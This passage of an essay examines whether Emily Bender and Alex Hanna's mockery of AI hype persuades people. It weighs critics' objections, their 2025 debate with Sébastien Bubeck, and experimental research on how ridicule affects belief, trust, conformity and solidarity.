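- AI has no precise definition. Bentham's Bulldog answers that explosions are hard to define too.
- No solid evidence shows that research is on a path to general intelligence. This is the one that matters, because if it were true there would be much less to fear. It was a more comfortable position when they wrote it in late 2024 than it is after the mathematical results of 2026.

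They also say that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which is reasonable and probably their best argument. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the claim isn't extraordinary, given that companies are spending fortunes trying to build very capable systems that can carry out long plans. Neither side develops the argument much further.

Bender and Hanna give reasons, so none of this is an appeal to ridicule. But most of their reasons are weak and address a straw man, a version of the worry that few worriers hold. Their joke about "p(doom)", the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe, is better. They call such numbers "mathy-looking" and say the numbers are based on fantasy rather than data. Nobody has a dataset of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the probability, but an unreliable estimate of a risk isn't evidence that the risk is small.

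The podcast and newsletter come closer to the fallacy. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, the hosts titled their May episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) and described the panel as the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism". In September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) wrote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* of people who believe they are building "a machine god" and of a "Doomerist tempest" that had escaped its teacup. They were writing for readers whose friends and relatives were frightened, and they referred those readers to a reading list for the reasons behind the jokes. The list begins with their own Chapter 6, where the reasons are weak.

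Bender sometimes declines to argue. When the journalist Robert Wright asked her how she could be sure that AIs aren't conscious, given that nobody can be certain even about other people, she answered that she talks only to people who take her humanity for granted. Her worry about people who belittle humanity to make machines look good is legitimate. But Wright was raising the problem of other minds, an old puzzle in philosophy, and she could have answered him without conceding anything about chatbots.

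### Who enjoys the tone

A milder objection is that the mockery pleases only people who already agree. In May 2026 HASTAC, an online network for scholars of the humanities and technology, published reviews of the book chapter by chapter. Alp Eren Pirli, who reviewed the first chapter, warned that some readers may find the tone "too dismissive and snarky", and noted that Bender and Hanna admit to it. He liked the snark himself, and thought it works because it alternates with sincere passages about people these systems have harmed, such as Black people arrested after false facial recognition matches. Mulvihill, who reviewed the last chapter, expected regular users of AI to struggle with the chapter's suggestions, though she approved of them.

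Several professional reviewers thought the humor strengthened the book. The Los Angeles Review of Books wrote that much of the book's force depends on a tone "both straightforward and sharply comical". The Guardian called Bender and Hanna "refreshingly sarcastic", and Nature's reviewer credited them with a "humorous but critical eye". These quotations come from the website for *The AI Con*, which naturally omits the least flattering reviews. They are good evidence that the jokes are funny but weaker evidence that they persuade, because a reviewer who finds sarcasm about AI refreshing was probably tired of AI already. Publishers Weekly, also quoted there, described the likely audience: "AI skeptics will find plenty of fodder for their critiques."

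New Scientist is a partial exception. Its reviewer found many of Bender and Hanna's arguments about social harm correct even if AI systems turn out to be "more powerful than they suggest". But the reviewer credits the book's arguments there and doesn't mention its jokes.

The readers who described their own AI use fit the objection quite well. The Goodreads reader who retold the screenwriting example had never used ChatGPT and thought that "pointing and laughing" at seven-fingered AI pictures was probably the best response to them. Lawson, who uses AI and recommends it, found the negativity grating long before the end. They are only two people, though, and neither reports having changed their mind.

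### Objections from the industry's other critics

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, criticize the usual response to hype, which is to correct it and teach people how the technology works. They think the accuracy of hype matters less than its effects, which are to concentrate money and power in the AI industry, spread the industry's products and leave the public with little say. They call this "AI entrenchment". They propose undermining the legitimacy of the people who produce the hype and building collective power to demand something else.

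This means ridicule can do something that fact-checking can't. Researchers who study hype call the people who produce it "hypers", and their Tech Policy Press article *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* points out that not everyone has the standing to start a wave of it. A chief executive needs people to take him seriously, and laughing at him directly undermines that. When Bender and Hanna talk about piercing Sam Altman's cultural bubble, they are doing what Chowdhary and her colleagues recommend. But much of their mockery, such as "It is mid" and "spicy autocomplete", corrects facts with a joke attached, and they hope to vaccinate the public against hype by improving its literacy.

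Jokes also won't build collective power by themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people have challenged AI systems, found that institutions often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible. It advises challengers to document the harm systematically and identify everyone involved in producing the system. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, which Bender and Hanna recount in their book, is that kind of evidence. Because it has a named victim and a date, it is much harder for an institution to ignore than a joke about piles of linear algebra.

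Luccioni and LaCroix worry about a different kind of backfire. The label "AI" covers chatbots, face recognition, small statistical models and imaginary superintelligences. They argue that protesters who denounce all of it at once accept this grouping and make "AI" seem like a single powerful thing, which is how companies want people to see it. They give the example of executives who justify enormous data centers by promising that "AI" will help solve climate change. Those data centers are for large language models, but the programs most useful to climate and materials scientists are mostly small and specialized.

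Bender and Hanna can fairly say that they were the first to complain that the term "AI" lumps unrelated technologies together to help sell them. Bender repeats the book's complaint in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from January 2026, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite her and the book on the point. One response is to replace the term, a tactic that *Research as Resistance* (2025) defends to researchers who study how people use computers. It argues that changing the language can disrupt hype and help people describe a technology's successes as well as its flaws.

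By that standard, some of the deflating names are better than others. "Synthetic text extruding machine" picks out one kind of system and clearly excludes software that reads X-rays. "Mathy maths" covers everything from a chatbot to a weather forecast, so it lumps different systems together as badly as "AI" does, and it would be an awkward term for reporting a success. Luccioni and LaCroix also have a minor objection to SALAMI, because they think the word "systematic" is too generous to the research.

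The bluntest objection is to the phrase "stochastic parrot". In August 2026 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and has warned for years about what AI may do to workers, said that you need to "have your head in the sand" to think AI is a stochastic parrot now. He told Fortune that part of the left refuses any argument that AI has capabilities, and called this refusal "very unproductive" (Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). But he still says the models need a lot of "babysitting", sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and fears mass joblessness.

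Bender could reply that Acemoglu has misread the phrase. Her argument is about meaning, so good performance doesn't refute it. Samuel Bowman, then a computer scientist at New York University, explained in 2021 that if "meaning" is the link between words and the world outside language, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text, consult it for every sentence, and still count as working without meaning. The argument is sound on that definition, but it can't be used to predict how well the program translates. But people laugh at the comparison because a parrot has no idea what it's talking about, and they also assume a parrot can't do skilled work. Anyone who hears the phrase without reading the paper will take it as a claim about ability, as Acemoglu did.

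Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, also predicted that researchers would lose credibility by playing down what language models could do, often in reaction to hype. For example, they were still citing a 2017 paper that had fooled reading-comprehension programs with added sentences. On one version of that test, the best 2017 program scored 39 out of 100, and by 2019 a newer one scored 69. Bowman thought that stressing such failures to discourage companies from using harmful systems would backfire. A manager who could see that a system worked would stop trusting experts who dismissed it, and wouldn't listen when they said, correctly, that it discriminated against job applicants. Acemoglu's remark that anyone who uses the models will see they aren't parrots is the reaction Bowman expected.

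Left-wing critics have argued about this among themselves. In February 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused prominent skeptics, including Bender and Doctorow, of dismissing the technology too easily. Aftermath, a site about video games and internet culture, replied that the article kept "creating ideas to shadowbox with then losing to them". The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, still likes the parrot image and describes AI agents working together as a "stochastic flock". But he accepts that the agents are improving and thinks this is no time to deny what users can see. He objects to what happens when the software works well enough for people to rely on it, as when a government automates decisions about benefits and wrongly refuses a retiree.

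A critic can mock AI hype while granting that language models are real. Doctorow (2026) does both in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, where he pictures AI company staff locking themselves in the bathroom, holding flashlights under their chins and moaning "AI" until they wet themselves in terror. The joke is as rude as anything on Bender and Hanna's podcast, and it's no better than their mockery as an argument against catastrophic risk. But he is laughing at the people and their self-importance, so the joke would still work if the models improved.

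### The same case without the jokes

Bender argued without mockery in a debate on whether chatbots really understand, held on 25 March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in California. Her opponent was Sébastien Bubeck, by then at OpenAI. Two years earlier, she and Hanna had made fun of his "Sparks" paper and Twitter picture. The moderator, Eliza Strickland of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, called the debate "fiery (but respectful)" in *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025).

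According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender began with her argument about form and meaning, and added that people also rely on context and cues from the speaker. She called it an extraordinary claim that AI systems understand, and said its defenders would need to open up the training data, because otherwise a test may only measure how closely a system models the text it learned from. She ended by urging people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she considers it "worse than nothing".

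Bubeck argued that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He agreed that benchmarks can't show it, and said that people have to probe a system in conversation to see how deep its understanding goes. He also agreed that treating chatbots as people is "not great", said that he too disliked the term "AI", and ended by calling the systems both parrot and spark. He may have believed all of this before he arrived, so we can't credit the civil tone for his concessions. But unlike listeners to the podcast's episode on his paper, the audience heard one of the field's best-known enthusiasts grant several of Bender's points and answer the rest.

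## Experiments on whether ridicule persuades

Researchers don't appear to have run an experiment on mocking AI hype. Bender and Hanna expect ridicule to make people less impressed by AI and more embarrassed to use it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, including conspiracy theories, false crime statistics, vaccines and a man changing a bicycle tire badly.

The experiments measured different possible effects of ridicule. It might lower belief in the claim being mocked, change how much people trust the person mocking it, make bystanders less willing to disagree, or strengthen solidarity among people who already agree. A podcast could be very good at strengthening solidarity without changing anyone's mind.

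### Belief in the mocked claim

The closest thing to a direct test is a Hungarian experiment by Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), reported in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*. They played people a recording alleging a conspiracy of bankers, Jews and the European Union against Hungary, and asked how far they agreed with eight statements about it. Each person then heard one of three replies or a weather forecast, chosen at random. The rational reply used facts and figures to point out logical flaws in the theory. The ridiculing reply derided the same flaws and made believers look silly, for instance by mentioning people who believe in lizard men. The third was an appeal for sympathy with the groups that the theory blamed. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions again.

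Among the 709 people who listened to the end, the rational and ridiculing replies lowered belief by almost the same small amount. Cohen's d measures such changes by dividing the difference by the typical spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Belief fell by 0.13 after the rational reply and 0.11 after ridicule, which is roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88. It fell by 0.05 after the appeal to sympathy, which could be due to chance. In final scores, the rational reply had a clear advantage over the weather forecast group (0.27), while ridicule's advantage (0.20) just missed the usual standard for ruling out chance.

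So ridicule probably worked a little, but it came with arguments. It also targeted believers, which makes it closer to the book's advice to troll a friend who shares AI pictures than to the podcast's usual mockery of companies. Orosz and his colleagues think that people back away from a belief when the group that holds it looks ridiculous. They cite Stetson Kennedy's exposure of the Ku Klux Klan's secret handshakes and passwords in the 1940s, after which, they say, recruitment fell to zero within two weeks. They give no source for this, and there is no control group to show whether the exposure caused the drop.

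Boukes and Hameleers (2022), in *Fighting lies with facts or humor*, tested a gentler mixture of fact-checking and humor on 849 Americans in October 2020. Most participants read a news article falsely reporting that crime was rising in the Miami area, and some versions blamed undocumented Latino immigrants. They then read an ordinary fact-check, a satirical one or an unrelated item about hurricanes. The satirical fact-check kept the real statistics and the verdict ("pants on fire") but carried the name of *The Onion*, a satirical news site, and included two jokes.

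Compared with the hurricane item, the ordinary fact-check lowered agreement with the false claims by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale, and the satirical one lowered it by 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version worked best on people who already leaned toward its position, while the satirical version worked regardless of people's prior views, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the unconvinced with jokes. But the jokes were mild. Readers rated the satirical version 4.3 out of 7 for satirical tone and the ordinary one 3.5, so some may barely have noticed them. The result shows that a couple of jokes needn't weaken a good correction, but not what effect the jokes would have had without the statistics.

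Insults didn't stop a correction from working either. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 American adults. Participants read an invented social media argument about either genetically modified food or a vaccine for a made-up disease, in which one person spread misinformation and another defended the science. Depending on the version, the defender replied politely, made the same arguments while swearing, insulting the opponent and typing in capitals, or never replied.

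Compared with silence, a polite reply improved attitudes toward the vaccine or food by 0.53, and a hostile one by 0.39. Compared directly with the polite reply, the hostile one improved attitudes by 0.13 less and intentions by 0.08 less, though the second difference could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the arguments. Shupei Yuan and Colin Kuehl found a worse effect in 2023. Their aggressive messages about climate change made people less likely to support action, according to Torres Vera in *Do climate change communications need more f\*\*\*ing aggression?* Their topic was different, and they were asking people to act, which may be harder to achieve when the message includes swearing.

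Hearing jokes that make no argument may have very little effect on people. *Is It You or Is It Me?*, a 2010 article about ridicule by Janes and Olson, describes earlier experiments in which hearing disparaging jokes about men or lawyers didn't change people's attitudes toward either group. In a later experiment, though, people who recited disparaging jokes about Newfoundlanders then expressed more negative stereotypes of them than people who recited other jokes. If telling jokes affects people more than hearing them does, the podcast's mockery may have its strongest effect on the viewers who type jokes into the live chat and repeat "mathy maths" to their friends, though those viewers probably needed the least persuading.

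### Trust in the person mocking

In experiments by Schmid and Werner, readers judged a hostile defender's comments far less competent than a polite defender's, a difference of 0.80. The researchers also found signs that this lower opinion slightly weakened the defender's influence. Seeming less competent might not matter in a single argument with a stranger, but it could matter for Bender and Hanna, who hope people will keep coming back to them as experts.

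*Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (Yeo, Freiling and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide because it tested jokes rather than swearing, and it is also the closest in format to a podcast. The researchers played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist discussing a form of geothermal energy, with gentle satire, harsh satire or no satire. Professional science comedy writers wrote the jokes. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists*, listeners thought the scientist sounded more aggressive in both satirical versions, even the gentle one. The more aggression they heard, the less they trusted the scientist. The researchers randomly assigned the clips, but not how aggressive listeners found them, so some listeners may have found the jokes nasty because they already distrusted the scientist.

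An October 2020 experiment using jokes about AI had more encouraging results. Researchers showed 2,212 Americans a Twitter conversation in which a fictional scientist posted a cartoon about self-driving cars. The funnier people found the conversation, the more they liked the scientist and the more legitimate they considered the conversation as a source of scientific information. This is also a correlation, and the researchers had deliberately kept the satire light to avoid a backlash. They were concerned that people who are funny enough could get others to listen to them on subjects they know little about.

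The two sets of results can both be right, because a joke can amuse a listener and also sound hostile, and trust may depend on which impression is stronger. Janes and Olson found that the target matters too. They showed people a video lesson on writing haiku, in which a professor made mild jokes about himself, made the same jokes about someone else or made none. Viewers found the self-mocking professor warmer and respected him more. They rated the professor who mocked someone else about the same as the one who didn't joke.

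Bender and Hanna's mockery ranges from gentle to harsh. Hanna's improvised songs are gentle, and Bender's "naive little me" is a joke at her own expense. Calling a forecast "absolutely batshit" or a paper's authors racists is closer to what the hostile defender did. The experiments suggest that a newcomer will trust the hosts less after harsh remarks like these, even if the argument that comes with them is sound.

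### Willingness to disagree

Ridicule can also make bystanders conform more, an effect Janes and Olson call "jeer pressure". In one of their experiments, people watched eight minutes of a stand-up comedian who made fun of another person, made fun of himself or told jokes with no target. They then rated how funny some cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings supposedly from earlier participants. The researchers had invented those ratings and given the worst cartoons the highest scores. People who had watched someone else being ridiculed followed the false ratings more closely than the other two groups did.

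They also seemed more afraid of failing. In a ring toss game, they tended to stand either so close to the peg that they could hardly miss or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing. Janes and Olson found both effects again with a video about changing a bicycle tire, in which an assistant mocked a clumsy instructor. This time, people who had seen the ridicule were also quicker to recognize words such as "humiliated" and "mocked", which suggests that rejection was on their minds. The comedian and the assistant were only on tape, so they posed no threat to viewers. The 2010 article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to say how much jeer pressure would matter outside a laboratory.

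Ridicule can also change what people do. Janes and Olson describe a study in which university students received one of three course handouts. Students whose handout had cartoons ridiculing people who skipped the reading did better on a surprise quiz than those whose handout had plain insults or a gentle reminder. In another study, young children watched puppets being corrected for bad behavior. Ridicule influenced six-year-olds more than commands or suggestions did, but this wasn't true of four-year-olds. These results give some support to Hanna's idea that trolling children about chatbots works better than a ban, at least for children old enough to feel embarrassed.

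But embarrassment can make people hide a habit without giving it up. Someone whose friends "troll the hell out of" them for sharing an AI picture may stop sharing the pictures but keep making them. Jeer pressure also pushes people toward whatever the group around them seems to think. Among the podcast's regulars, that would discourage a listener from admitting that a chatbot helped with something. In an office that has gone "completely gaga" for AI, mockery of the doubters would silence the people Bender wants to encourage.

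Ridicule and abuse can also silence their targets. Schmid and Werner cite research on scientists during the pandemic, in which those who had suffered more personal attacks said the experience had affected their readiness to speak in public. Bender and Hanna know this from being targets themselves. A vice president at Google can probably tolerate a joke about an essay, but the same joke might discourage a junior researcher from writing another.

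### Solidarity among people who already agree

Bender and Hanna report the most success with morale, which none of these experiments measured directly. The closest evidence comes from Boukes and Hameleers, who asked Democrats and Republicans to rate supporters of both parties. The gap between people's feelings for their own side and for the other, measured on a scale from −9 to 9, was 0.92 points wider among those who had read the satirical fact-check than among those who had read about hurricanes. A wider gap could mean that people felt warmer toward their own side, which would be a kind of solidarity, or colder toward the other. The satirical and ordinary fact-checks didn't differ significantly on this measure, so it isn't clear that the jokes were responsible.

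Older experiments also bear on the catharsis that the podcast promises at the start of each episode. Janes and Olson report that these have mostly found the reverse of Freud's view that hostile jokes let people vent their aggression harmlessly. In a 1978 experiment, male students who had seen hostile humor behaved more aggressively toward another person than students who had seen nothing funny, while harmless humor made students less aggressive. Listeners may still benefit from feeling less alone after an episode, but they may not be any calmer about AI companies.

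### How far the results apply to AI hype

Some experiments have tested milder ways than ridicule of making AI sound less impressive. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched short videos that presented language models as companions, machines or tools. The companion video led people to credit the models with more developed thoughts and feelings. The machine and tool videos changed attitudes toward the models but not beliefs about their mental capacities. In another experiment, 815 people read passages about AI with or without language that made it sound human, and the wording made no substantial difference to their opinions. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change their opinions.

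These results are discouraging for the phrase "synthetic text extruding machine", which is supposed to correct people's beliefs by changing the words. It may be easier to raise people's opinion of a chatbot than to lower it. But none of the wording in these experiments was meant to be funny, and a single passage is much less exposure than hearing the same joke every fortnight for three years.

The podcast also has a different audience from the experiments. Experimenters decide who hears the ridicule, so their averages include people who would have switched it off. The podcast's listeners choose it, and it can do little to change the minds of those who already think AI is overhyped. Other people can still hear its jokes through shared clips and friends, but usually without the show's hour of argument. The ridicule that lowered belief in Hungary and the United States came with arguments or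 statistics, so a full episode resembles those experiments more closely than a catchphrase does. However, an hour also gives a newcomer much longer to decide that the hosts are hostile.

The biggest difference is in the targets. Crime in Miami was falling, so Boukes and Hameleers could count any loss of belief in the false article as a success. Bender and Hanna mock forecasts and disputed judgments as well as settled falsehoods. A listener they persuaded in 2025 that AI coding was a "fad" ended up worse informed. Schmid and Werner also found that misinformation was only slightly less persuasive when the person spreading it was hostile.

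A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could edit an episode of the podcast into one version with only the arguments, one with only the jokes and one with both, and play them to people who had never heard of the show. A month later, they could ask the listeners whether they believed various claims about AI, some that had held up and some that hadn't. If the jokes lowered belief in both kinds equally, they would be making people more cynical about AI without making them better at spotting hype.
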